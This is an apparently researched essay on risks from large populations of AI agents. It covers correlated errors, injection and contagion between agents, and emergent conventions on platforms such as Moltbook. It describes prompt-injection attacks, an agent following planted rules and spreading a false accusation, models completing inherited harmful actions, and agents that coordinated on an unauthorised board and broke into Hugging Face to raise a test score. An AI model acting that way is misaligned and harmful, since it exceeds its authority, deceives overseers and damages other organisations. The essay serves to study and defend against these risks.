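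The reported significance of this result is probably too strong, because each model appears in six of the 21 pairs and the pairs are therefore not independent observations. Ross and colleagues list eight models, two from each of four companies, and any seven of those contain only three same-company pairs. That is too few to show that a shared company makes no difference. The remainders are also not necessarily mistakes. Two capable models might trade alike because both interpret the analysts' views sensibly, while a weak model trades erratically.

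The evidence that capable models share mistakes is stronger. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random guessing. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even after the researchers accounted for whether the models came from the same company. Some of this agreement may be harmless, since a good model's wrong answers are more likely to be nearly right.

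Ross and colleagues then simulated a market in one asset over 100 rounds. The asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Some traders were agents that all ran the same model, and the rest bought and sold at random. The researchers repeated this for three models and ran each condition five times. The larger the agents' share of the market, the more closely the price followed the true value. The agents' similarity did no harm here because they all received roughly accurate information and acted on it.

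The result reversed when every agent read the same misleading commentary. In each round, eight comments claimed that the displayed estimate of the asset's value was 25–30% too high and told the agents to trade on a lower figure. When only agents traded, the pricing error reached five to seven times that of a market of random traders. Depending on the model, only 42% to 68% of orders moved the price towards the true value, compared with all orders under neutral commentary.

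This simulation clearly demonstrates correlated failure and the herding that financial regulators warn about, but it is an extreme case. It had only three runs per condition, and all the traders had the same source of news. The misleading commentary included instructions on how to trade, so the experiment partly measures obedience. Human traders who obeyed the same instructions would also have mispriced the asset. The simulation also doesn't test the claim in the paper's title, since three models are too few to show that the better ones did more damage.

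### Does it help to use several models?

Begin and colleagues found that correlation was considerably lower when different models were mixed than when copies of one model were used. Ross and colleagues made a different comparison. They included no copies in their correlation test, and examined whether two different models are more alike if one company made both. They concluded that buying from more companies does not address the main cause of correlation.

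The larger study by Kim and colleagues found an effect in between. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by about seven percentage points on one leaderboard and two on another, but sharing a company had no significant effect when models rated résumés. *When Agents Disagree* (2026) also reports substantially higher correlation within model families than across them. So replacing some copies with a different model probably reduces shared failures quite a lot, and choosing one from a different company reduces them a little more, but even then the agents are not close to independent.

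With the correlations that Begin and colleagues measured, a million agents sharing one model would count as 1.5 independent agents. Splitting them evenly among five models would raise this to 2.2, and even an unlimited supply of different models would raise it only to 2.5. A rule requiring deployers to use several models would therefore have modest effects on this measure.

Deployers can also vary the copies of a single model. Begin and colleagues gave ten agents different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, and the correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.44 with no loss of accuracy. That is nearly as good as mixing models. Making each agent's word choices more random also reduced correlation, but too much randomness made the answers noticeably worse.

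A recent finding that leading models make almost the same errors is much less worrying than it looks. *Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) collected daily stock recommendations from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek between February and November 2026. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96, which made the three models equivalent to 1.03 independent ones. But this rests on 177 cases from one person's records, and in nearly all of them every model recommended buying. Models that give the same recommendation on the same stock are bound to be right or wrong together. The 177 cases also exclude days when any of the three made no buy or sell call, and much of their disagreement may have been on those days.

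Mixing models can reduce accuracy if some of them are worse. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (Kim, 2026, a different Kim) tested majority votes among every possible trio from pools of 20 to 30 models. On three tests, the vote beat the trio's best member in only 10%, 5% and 0.6% of trios. Yet in every trio, another member correctly answered at least one question that the best one got wrong. Voting mostly failed to use these correct answers because the two weaker models often outvoted the best one. Beating the best member is a strict standard, since a deployer may not know in advance which model is best.

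Correlated errors also weaken the common safeguard of having one AI system check another. Kim and colleagues found that when a model graded others, it overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models' errors were also correlated with those of a different kind of automated grader. The language models repeated nearly all of one such grader's confident mistakes. A deployer who buys a checker from another vendor should therefore measure how often it makes the same mistakes as the system it checks before relying on it.

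### Rejected by every employer

The best real-world evidence comes from hiring software that predates today's agents. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants with online games. The data cover about 4 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Pymetrics used 555 models for 1,746 positions, so some positions shared a model. It trained the models on the game results of employers' current staff in each role. If an applicant applied for another pymetrics-screened position within 330 days, the company reused their game results.

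Among people who applied to four positions, the software rejected 10% from all four. If each position had independently rejected the average share of applicants, about 42%, the figure would have been roughly 3%. Among people who applied to ten positions, the software rejected 4% from all ten, again more than chance would predict. In the researchers' simulation, an applicant would need 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

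For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed another team's experiment, which sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms. Each firm used its own mixture of people and software, and the pattern of rejections was almost exactly what independent decisions would produce. The comparison is imperfect, because the invented applicants were designed to be about equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ability. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of the real applicants' ability, so some of those whom every model rejected may have been unsuited to the jobs.

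The hiring data also show that separate models can fail together because they use the same information. In Ross and colleagues' theory, too, mixing models removes the errors that come from a shared model but not those that come from shared circumstances. They never tested a market with mixed models, but all three of their models were badly misled when tested separately, so a mixture would probably have been misled as well.

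Kim and colleagues simulated hiring in which firms used language models to choose the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms chose at random, almost every applicant would get at least one interview. When the firms used 20 different models, about 20% of applicants got none. If all the firms had used the same model, they would have interviewed the same quarter of applicants, leaving 75% without an interview. Using different models therefore helped a lot, but it still left far more people without an interview than independent choices would have.

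### How much harm does monoculture do?

Raghavan has since become more sceptical of the case against monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) conclude that monoculture is "less problematic than its critics have supposed". If there are 90 jobs and 100 applicants, ten people will end up without a job whether the firms use one algorithm or 90. An applicant rejected by every algorithm at first may still get a job, because firms move down their lists as the top candidates accept other offers.

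Hedden and Raghavan also point out that people's judgments were never independent of one another. Hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents, so replacing them with one algorithm may reduce variety less than it seems. A single system can also combine many assessments. In their simulations, firms that shared the average of many independent assessments hired better people than firms that each used their own, and both did better than firms that shared a single assessment.

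The losses in the original hiring model are also limited. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves that in a more general version of the model, when firms choose freely among rankings, the total value of the people they hire is at least half of the best achievable. The proof assumes that each ranking is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. In Kim and colleagues' simulation, employers did best when each used a recent, accurate model, even though those models agreed with each other more than randomly selected models did. This suggests that accuracy can matter more than variety.

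These arguments are persuasive for hiring, where a fixed number of jobs limits how far a shared mistake can spread. Many agents do work that has no such limit. If a hundred lenders' agents all misread the same document, no rival lender accepts the applicants they wrongly refuse, and nothing limits how many of them approve the same fraud. The proof also concerns average results, while the main danger of correlation is that failures happen together. An insurer could tolerate agents that wrongly pay one claim in a thousand, but perhaps not if they paid all of the year's bad claims in the same week.

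## How do faults and attacks spread from one agent to another?

Agents that share a model can fail together without any contact. They can also pass failures to one another. A wrong fact, a faulty tool or a planted instruction can change what one agent does, and that agent's output can then change what others do. Researchers have shown in the laboratory that this can happen, and people already try to cause it on the open internet. No large outbreak seems to have been documented yet among the agents that consumers and companies ordinarily use.

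### Text that an agent obeys

The best-known attack on agents is prompt injection, in which someone places text where an agent will read it and treat it as an instruction. Ordinary software can keep commands separate from data, but a language model receives its owner's instructions, a web page and a stranger's email as one sequence of tokens, and nothing in that sequence reliably shows who has the right to give orders. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls prompt injection a structural feature of these systems rather than a fixable bug. Training can make a model much better at ignoring such text, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

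An injected instruction can spread from one agent to another if it also makes the agent pass it on. This is called prompt infection, a name Reid and colleagues trace to a 2024 paper by Lee and Tiwari. Faults can also spread without an attacker. If one agent invents a part number and saves it in a shared file, every agent that reads the file may order the wrong part.

Reid and colleagues describe three routes by which faults and attacks spread between agents. The most obvious is a direct message, which can spread them when the recipient trusts whatever another agent sends. They cite an experiment in which adding one persuasive, dishonest agent to a debate lowered the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points.

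Shared tools and data connect agents that never exchange a message. For example, if agents at dozens of repair firms looked up prices in the same online catalogue, an error there would reach every firm, even those that had vetted their own agents thoroughly.

Agents also affect one another through public signals, such as prices and ratings, which many agents read and their actions then change. Suppose a repair firm gets a bad rating by mistake and a few households' agents stop booking it. Other agents may take the drop in bookings as further evidence against the firm and stop booking it too. A filter for suspicious instructions would not catch this, because every message is an ordinary booking or cancellation.

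### When does an infection grow?

Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, a September study from the Chinese company Tencent, borrow a model from epidemiology. Its central quantity is the reproduction number, R, the average number of new cases that each case causes. Suppose an affected agent reaches 10 others a day, 5% of them act on the content and pass it on, and clean-up takes three days. Then:

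R = 10 × 0.05 × 3 = 1.5

One case leads to 1.5 in the next round, 2.25 in the round after, and about 58 in the tenth. That makes about 171 cases in total within a month.

Halving the 5% reduces R to 0.75, so each round is smaller than the last. The expected total is then 1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + …, which equals 1/(1 − 0.75), or four cases. Halving the number of contacts or the clean-up time would have the same effect. A defence therefore only needs to stop enough transmissions to bring R below 1.

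Luck also matters when there are few cases. If each of the 30 contacts has an independent 5% chance of causing a new case, about 40% of infections that start from one agent die out on their own, even though R is 1.5. A few incidents that died out are therefore weak evidence that a network is safe.

Real agent networks break several of the model's assumptions:

- **Agents have similar numbers of contacts.** In fact a few tools have a huge number of users, which makes them attractive targets, as *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out. If 10,000 agents called a compromised tool and 5% acted on its output, there would be 500 cases in the first round. Halving the 5% would still leave 250.
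- **Each contact is a fresh chance.** Copies of one model tend to respond alike, so nearly all of them may refuse one text and nearly all obey another. An agent may also deal with the same ten agents every day. If those that refuse once always refuse, R is only 0.5.
- **Clean-up lasts.** Wu and colleagues allow for agents that become vulnerable again after a reset. An agent can be reinfected as soon as it rereads the file that caused the problem.
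- **The content stays the same.** An agent may reword an instruction before passing it on, and a filter that caught the original could miss the new version.

Some of these make outbreaks more likely and others less, so testing a single agent isn't enough to determine R. Wu and colleagues say R has to be estimated separately for each deployment.

### Continuing another agent's harmful work

Wu and colleagues, who also did not measure R, tested two things that an outbreak would need: a path between agents, and recipients that act on what they receive.

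The researchers built 20 simulated office and technical tasks, such as handling a refund or medical email, to test how models respond to another model's unfinished work. A model with weakened safeguards first received a harmful request, looked up the relevant facts correctly, and took a prohibited action inside a simulator. The researchers then deleted the action's result and everything after it, so that the action looked prepared but not yet carried out. They gave this shortened record to another model as its own earlier work, with only an instruction to continue. For comparison, they also gave each model a legitimate version of the task and, separately, the harmful request with no earlier work. The table shows how often four models carried out the prohibited action.

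| Model | Legitimate task | Harmful request alone | Inherited harmful work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

A model that usually refuses a harmful request may still complete the task if another agent seems to have started it. The prepared action seems to matter more than the reasoning before it. When the researchers cut the records short, GLM-5.3 Flash did harm in 6 of the 22 runs where the record still ended in a complete action, and in none of the other 38.

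Each percentage in the table comes from only 20 runs. Qwen's five-point rise may well be chance, since only three tasks changed, two for the worse and one for the better. Zero failures in 20 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%. The 40–95% range can't replace the 5% in the epidemic model, because the researchers delivered a complete harmful plan straight to the recipient and measured whether the recipient acted, not whether it would pass the plan on.

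Wu and colleagues looked for paths between agents in public software that tests many agents in parallel on tasks meant to be separate. In the default set-up of one coding tool, mini-SWE-agent, a program in one container (an isolated space for running software) could read new data from another. The researchers ran this check without an AI model and supplied the address themselves, so it shows that a path existed but not that an agent would find it.

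Disconnecting the receiving container from the network blocked the transfer, and the container could still do its own work. A second tool, Harbor, also blocked the transfer by giving each container a separate network by default. The study showed only these two interventions to work. It also recommends training models to reject harmful plans from other agents, labelling where messages come from, and quarantining affected agents, but it tested none of these.

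### Six agents and twenty researchers

*Agents of Chaos* describes a less controlled but more realistic test. In early 2026, Shapira and colleagues set up six OpenClaw agents with email accounts, a shared chat service and almost unrestricted control of their own virtual machines. Four ran Kimi K2.5 and two ran Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers made ordinary requests or tried to make the agents fail. The study's website (Shapira, 2026) sorts the sixteen case studies into ten vulnerabilities and six examples of protective behaviour. The researchers were searching for failures and did not record every unsuccessful attempt, so these counts do not give a failure rate.

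Two of the vulnerabilities involved content spreading through an agent called Ash. In one, a researcher persuaded Ash to keep a set of rules in an online document that the researcher could edit, and later added harmful rules. Ash followed them and tried to make another agent shut down by emailing it. Ash also sent other agents the link to the document without being asked. The case study does not report any other agent obeying the rules.

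In the other case, after the two weeks had ended, a researcher posed as Ash's owner and reported an invented emergency involving a named person. Ash emailed the false accusation to all its contacts, and within minutes several people were asking about it, so an attack can evidently spread through people as well as agents. Ash would also have posted the accusation on Moltbook, the social network for agents, but its account was suspended for an unrelated reason.

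Yet Ash also rejected more than 14 prompt injection attempts, including a fake system notice meant to spread from agent to agent. The failed attempts looked like attacks, whereas the rule document looked like a friendly joint project. An agent's record against obvious attacks may therefore be a poor predictor of how it handles subtle ones.

Agents can also pass warnings through the same connections that spread attacks. In the most encouraging case, a researcher separately asked the two Claude agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. Doug later read Mira's summary of the day in a shared channel and warned that the request fitted a pattern of manipulation, and Mira adopted a more cautious policy.

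Agreement between agents can mislead, though. In another case that the website counts as protective, Doug and Mira both rejected an email claiming that an impostor had taken over their owner's accounts. They checked by asking the very chat account that was supposedly in the impostor's hands, then treated each other's agreement as confirmation. They reached the right answer, but would probably have reached the same one if the email had been true. (A third "protective" case is simply Doug teaching Mira to download research papers.)

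### One tool, dozens of organisations

Reid and colleagues describe how a compromised tool could affect unrelated organisations. In their hypothetical example, many agents connect to a popular volunteer-run server that offers services such as market data or translation. An attacker slips a change into a routine update or takes over the server itself.

The tool keeps returning the expected data, so nothing appears to be wrong, but its answers now also contain instructions, which might tell an agent to send a copy of its working context to an outside address or make a small change to a later step. Some agents follow the instructions. Others pass them on when they summarise the answer for a colleague's agent or a partner company's. Within hours, agents in dozens of organisations are carrying out the instructions, and each organisation sees only a small oddity in its own logs.

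In the protected version of the example, publishers sign their tools cryptographically so that agents can check where a release came from. The operator of the tool directory can withdraw a bad tool quickly, agents treat whatever a tool returns as untrusted, and investigators can use logs to trace how the attack spread. Signing would help against someone impersonating the publisher, but not against an attacker who got the real publisher to accept a malicious update, because the publisher would sign that update too.

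Most such tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard introduced in late 2024 for connecting agents to outside services. The largest survey of them, *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) from the UK AI Security Institute, covers 177,436 tools on 19,388 public servers. Stein found signs that AI had helped to write 28% of the servers, which held 36% of the tools. Among newly published servers, the share with such signs rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026.

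Stein counted a server as AI-assisted if it had at least one trace of AI help, such as a coding agent credited as co-author or a settings file for one. The 62% is therefore the share of new servers with some AI assistance, not the share of code that AI wrote. The true share of AI-assisted servers is probably higher, because the method misses help that left no trace.

The study doesn't test whether these tools are less secure. But Anthropic's Claude accounts for 69% of the AI-assisted servers, and if it tended to make a particular security mistake, that mistake could appear in thousands of tools without any attacker's help. The share of downloads going to tools that let agents change things, not just read or analyse them, also rose from 27% to 65% in 16 months. An agent that obeys an injected instruction can do much more damage with these tools.

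### What has spread outside the laboratory?

Simulations have gone further than the tests above. Wu and colleagues cite *Agent Smith*, in which a manipulated image in one simulated agent's memory spread through a population as agents interacted in pairs. Outside the laboratory, the evidence is mostly of attempted attacks and weaknesses. Reid and colleagues cite a risk assessment that counted 506 injection attempts on Moltbook in 72 hours, at least 60 of them duplicate posts from one account. We can't tell from this count how many agents obeyed.

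Public records also list security flaws in agent tools, and *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) collects those that affect MCP. A published flaw shows that an attack was possible, but not that one spread. Reid and colleagues mention confirmed incidents involving malicious instructions in the documentation of agent "skills", which are downloadable packages of instructions. These incidents are evidence of attacks through a shared resource, but not of one agent infecting another.

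The closest thing to a documented outbreak involved OpenAI's agents. Wu and colleagues summarise an investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research into the attack on Hugging Face, which found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack. The agents undoubtedly shared information and coordinated on a large scale, but it is less clear how they all came to use the same board. This would be contagion only if one agent led others to the board through a hidden channel, and they may instead have found it independently or received the same clue in their tasks.

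### Which defences reduced it?

Isolation has the clearest support, because closing the network path completely stopped the transfer in Wu and colleagues' check. They also cite experiments in which groups coped better with faulty agents when members challenged one another's work or an inspector reviewed their messages. *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, which they also cite, found that defences against instructions that spread between agents could make the agents worse at working together.

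*Agents of Chaos* describes an agent, Ash, whose identity checks worked only partly. When a researcher took the name of Ash's owner in a channel they had already used, Ash detected that the account number was wrong and refused to cooperate. In a new private channel, without the earlier conversation, Ash accepted the same false name and let the researcher take over.

Most of the other defences that Reid and colleagues list are still only proposals for dealing with contagion. The epidemic model shows what each would have to change. Approved contact lists and rate limits reduce the number of agents that an infected agent can reach, and filters reduce the share of those agents that act on what they receive. Tags recording the source of each piece of data could shorten the clean-up.

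Rewording messages before they reach an agent could also disrupt an attack, but in Reid and colleagues' example, the harmful instructions survive being summarized. They suggest giving the rewording to a separate agent that has no permission to act, so that it can't do direct damage if it obeys a harmful instruction. Restricting agents' permissions more generally might not stop an infection from spreading, but it would limit what each affected agent could do.

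## Do groups of agents develop behaviour that nobody asked for?

Contagion only copies what some agent already had, but a group might also develop something that none of its members started with. People often confuse three claims about this. The most modest is that agents settle on shared conventions, which controlled experiments support well. A stronger claim is that agents divide labour without being told to, but the laboratory evidence for this is much weaker. The boldest is that a group can acquire aims or abilities that no member has. The best evidence for collective abilities comes from a single incident in July 2026. There is little good evidence for collective aims, although Moltbook, the social network for agents, briefly persuaded many people otherwise.

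### Agreeing on a name

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied how conventions form among AI agents using the naming game, which researchers had already tried on people. The software picks two agents at random, and each chooses a letter from a list of ten. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points; otherwise, both lose 50. Each agent sees the results of its last five meetings. The researchers tell each agent to maximise its score but never mention a wider population, so nobody asks the agents to agree as a group.

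In populations of 24 copies of one model, every agent still ended up using the same letter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two versions of Llama 3 agreed within about 15 rounds, and the older Llama 2 took longer. Populations of up to 200 agents also reached agreement. The winning letter varied from run to run, so chance early in a run evidently decided part of the result.

But some letters won far more often than others. For some models, this was partly because each agent preferred those letters from the start. The researchers checked this by sampling thousands of first choices from agents with no history. Given only Q and M, however, Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. By the third meeting it chose M 56.3% of the time, and whole populations then favoured M.

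The bias came from how the model responded to failure. Among agents whose first two meetings both failed, those that had just played Q against an M switched to M 85% of the time, while those that had just played M against a Q switched to Q only 45% of the time. A test of first choices can't detect this bias. Once M is slightly more common, it also matches more often, which makes it more common still.

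Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, followed this up with GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B, using eleven pairs of words such as "her" and "his". To simulate large populations with less computation, they recorded how likely each model was to choose each word after every possible history, then ran agents from those records. The results closely matched those from live models. Interaction sometimes strengthened the agents' initial preference, sometimes created one, and sometimes reversed it. QwQ and Phi-4 populations settled on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama populations settled on "his", even though single agents of all four models started with nearly the same preferences.

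Larger populations were also more predictable. Above a certain size, every run that reached agreement ended on the same word. This threshold ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A pilot with 50 agents could therefore give mixed results and look harmless, while a deployment of 50,000 would reach the same outcome every time.

### Overturning a convention

Flint Ashery and colleagues also tried to change conventions after a population had agreed on them. They added agents that always gave the other answer, and the whole population switched once there were enough of them. The share needed ranged from 2% (one agent among 48) to 67%, depending on the model and on which answer the population had started with. In similar experiments with people, the share was about 25%.

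In these experiments any agent could meet any other, but most real agents deal with only some of the others. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) tests simulated agents connected in networks. In a network of 10,000 agents with a few well-connected hubs, the median share of stubborn agents needed to overturn a convention was 3% if they occupied the hubs, 16% if they were scattered at random, and 35% if they had the fewest connections. An attacker who placed them at the hubs would need about 300 agents instead of the 1,600 needed with random placement, and could run all of them while posing as separate participants (a Sybil attack).

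The network also occasionally changed which convention the agents adopted. GPT-4o agents almost always settled on "tall" over "short" when they could all meet, but nearly always on "short" when each had only four neighbours. A developer who tests agents in one arrangement and deploys them in another may get a different and less secure convention.

### Did nobody really ask for it?

*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) proposes three tests for whether a group of agents has a norm. First, the agents' behaviour must become more alike. Second, the agents must maintain that similarity by rewarding or penalising one another, which rules out animals that all drink at the only water hole. Third, repeated runs under similar conditions must be able to end differently, which rules out cases where the situation forces one outcome. The naming game passes all three tests in small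 populations but fails the third in populations large enough that the same word always wins.

Anagnou and Salge's more basic objection is that the experimenters rewarded the agents for matching, which theorists have known for decades produces conventions. The experiments therefore show that agents can sustain a norm, but not which norms they would form in ordinary use. An agent that buys supplies for a firm may have instructions to "get a good deal" and a trained tendency to be helpful to the supplier's agent, but earn no points for either. Nobody can predict from a payoff table what thousands of such agents would settle on.

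I think this objection limits the result but doesn't refute it. The payments explain why pairs of agents tried to match, but not why a population of GPT-4o agents chose "his". Some evidence also suggests that models already have social tendencies that could support norms. Anagnou and Salge cite an experiment by Bito and colleagues in which models voted in simulated meetings. Five of the six models gave in to the majority more often under social pressure, for example when the ballot was named instead of secret.

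A bigger gap is that the naming-game studies above all used models from 2023 to early 2025, and Passaro and colleagues reused Flint and colleagues' records. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) describes runs with live models on networks, but with only 16 agents. No one seems to have replicated the results with the leading models of late 2026.

### Do agents take on different roles?

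Conventions make agents more alike, but to divide labour, agents must differ in useful ways. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, used a guessing game to test whether they do. Ten agents each name a whole number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot communicate, do not know how many are playing, and learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

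Identical agents do badly at this game. If the target is 254 and all ten guess 30, the total is 300, and if they all then drop to 25, it is 250. As long as they all guess the same whole number, the total is a multiple of ten and can never be 254. Some agents have to keep their guess while others change theirs. Riedl cites earlier research in which groups of people reliably solved the game by settling into these roles.

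Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions. In the first, the agents received only the rules. In the second, each agent also received a persona with a name, an occupation and a personality. In the third, the agents received personas and an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. Riedl then tested whether agents kept to their own habits of guessing high or low, and whether the guesses of three agents together helped to predict the group's next error. Riedl used shuffled versions of the data to estimate how much of these patterns could be due to chance.

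Agents given only the rules differed mainly through random drift, and the trios' guesses predicted nothing. Personas made the differences more stable, but the guesses still didn't fit together. Only the extra instruction produced stable roles that complemented one another. Nobody had assigned those roles, so in a sense the agents divided the labour themselves, but only after a good deal of prompting.

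It is also unclear how much the roles helped. The three conditions did not differ significantly in how often groups hit the target. Riedl found that groups succeeded more often when they had both complementary roles and a shared direction, but this is a correlation within the data, not a difference between the conditions. In repeats with other models, Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3 succeeded more often with personas. A small version of Llama mostly failed, and Qwen3 agents sometimes got stuck in endless reasoning loops.

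One of the statistical results is puzzling. On a broad test of whether a group was more than the sum of its parts, only about 3.5% of groups passed individually at a threshold that 5% should pass by chance, yet the combined result for all the groups was highly significant. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) recommends this family of tests for anyone who claims that a team of agents is more than its members. Testing the claim would be better than just asserting it, but the evidence on roles still comes from one artificial game and models that are now old.

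Riedl's persona condition may be common in practice, since users often give their agents different personalities and instructions. Users are probably much less likely to tell an agent to consider what other agents will do. So I expect agents in ordinary use to differ from one another, but not to coordinate their differences unless someone designs them to.

### Who was posting on Moltbook?

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a forum where only AI agents may post. Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw. Within days, posts appeared about the agents' consciousness, a lobster-themed religion called Crustafarianism, and the end of humanity. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity". Meta bought the site in March, according to a Reuters report listed in *Form Without Function* (2026).

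Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that about 17,000 people owned the site's 1.5 million agents, or one owner for every 88 agents. The security company's researchers had found Moltbook's whole database open to anyone. The site didn't limit registrations, so one person could create a million agents with a short program. People could also post while posing as agents.

The 88-to-1 ratio does not mean that a typical owner ran 88 working agents. A few people may have registered most of the accounts, and few accounts did anything. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, collected two weeks of posts, and the numbers shrink quickly:

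| What the count covers | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | About 1,500,000 | Wiz |
| Agents among the authors in two weeks of data | 55,932 | Li |
| Agents with at least five posts | 9,838 | Li |
| Those that also posted at regular intervals | 1,510 | Li |

The last row comes from Li's attempt to separate agents that ran by themselves from those that people directed. Gal Nagli of Wiz, quoted in Fortune (2026), described the network as "largely humans operating fleets of bots". But ownership records can't show who decided what to post, since an owner may dictate every word or leave the agent alone for weeks.

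Li used the timing of posts instead. OpenClaw agents check Moltbook on a regular cycle, usually at intervals of at least four hours, whereas people prompt their agents whenever they like. For each agent, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap, so perfectly regular posting scores 0. Li counted agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as under human influence. By this measure, 15.3% of the agents with at least five posts were autonomous and 54.8% were under human influence, with the rest in between.

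I would not rely on these percentages. A version of Li's paper dated five days earlier covered a shorter period, used somewhat different rules, and reported shares of 26.5% and 36.8%. Regular check-ins also don't guarantee regular posts, because the agent decides each time whether to post. If it posts at random with probability q at each check-in, its score is √(1 − q). An agent that posts half the time would score about 0.71 with no human involved, and it would have to post at more than three-quarters of its check-ins to count as autonomous.

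Li's main check on the method was a shutdown at the start of February, after which owners had to log their agents in again. Li reports in one passage that agents under human influence came back first, and in another that agents that posted on a regular schedule did, so the shutdown can't confirm the method. Even a reliable timing test wouldn't show whether an agent's ideas came from its owner, because an agent may post on its own schedule about a religion that its owner described in its personality file.

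### Where the viral posts came from

Li also traced six themes that had made headlines and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent. Posts about consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency each started with an agent that posted irregularly. The first anti-human manifesto came from an agent in the middle range of regularity. Such posts became about seven times rarer after the shutdown. The phrase "my human" appeared in the instructions that Moltbook gave every agent. The origin of the supposed secret language remained unclear.

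This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Li could classify the timing of only four of the six originators, and four agents picked at random would include no autonomous ones about half the time if only 15.3% of agents counted as autonomous. The fall in anti-human posts is more persuasive, but the phrase "my human" also became about a quarter as common, which Li attributes to a disruption in the site's suggestions. Human direction is a likely explanation for the most dramatic posts, but Li has not proved it.

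The evidence of outright manipulation is much stronger. Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments in Li's initial data, nearly all on one day. When two of them commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart.

### A society, or the text of one?

*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) studied 27,269 Moltbook agents over nine days and found evidence both for and against behaviour that nobody asked for. It reports that governance, economies and organised religion emerged within three to five days. But it detected these by counting keywords, and agents can write about government without having one. The main community for the Crustafarian religion had 51 subscribers.

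Zhang and colleagues found much less of a society when they looked at who replied to whom. Only 4.1% of the pairs that interacted did so in both directions. Nearly 89% of comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment, and no thread went more than four levels deep. Almost half the communities went silent within an hour of being created. Li found even lower reciprocity, at 1.09%, compared with 20–30% in human social networks, but had only 11.6% of the comments, so many return comments may be missing. The software probably also limited back-and-forth, since an agent that runs every few hours and reads the newest posts has little chance to continue a conversation.

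Two other studies disagree with each other more directly. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, followed 148,000 agents for a month and concluded that they respond strongly to social rewards, converge on the norms of each community and enforce them. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports no meaningful adaptation, no lasting leaders and no shared points of reference.

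Both could be partly right. Agents in one community may write in the same style because each has just read the same popular posts, even if none of them remembers or influences a particular partner. Under Anagnou and Salge's definition, to show that the style is a norm, researchers would have to remove the agents' means of rewarding and penalising one another and see whether the style disappeared. Observers of a live website cannot do that. Anagnou and Salge suggest replaying a platform's logs without those rewards and penalties, which seems a promising way to settle the matter.

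Moltbook's vote counts are also suspect. One agent had published working code that exploited a flaw in the voting system. Three of the four highest-scoring posts that Zhang and colleagues list, each with more than half a million points, came from accounts that Li identified as part of a four-account bot farm. Somebody may have bought or faked these votes, so the scores are weak evidence for Zhang and colleagues' inference that philosophical appeals to "awaken" are the most effective attacks on agents. The same problem affects the finding, cited in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026), that the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of all upvotes.

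Moltbook is therefore good evidence that agents can very quickly produce text like that of a society, and that people can easily mistake the result for a real one. It provides some evidence that agents develop shared conventions, but very little that they develop roles or collective aims. A controlled environment may be more informative. Passaro and colleagues mention one, Emergence World, in which groups of dozens of agents cooperated to create and maintain shared institutions.

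### Abilities and aims that no member has

The hundreds of OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were working together to improve a test score. According to METR (2026), they ran several large joint projects and reached milestones they could not have reached otherwise.

This is the strongest evidence so far that a group of agents can do things its members can't. It also suggests that newer models can divide work among themselves with less prompting than Riedl's agents needed. But it is only one incident, and an investigation afterwards can't replace a controlled comparison, such as giving a single agent the same total computing time.

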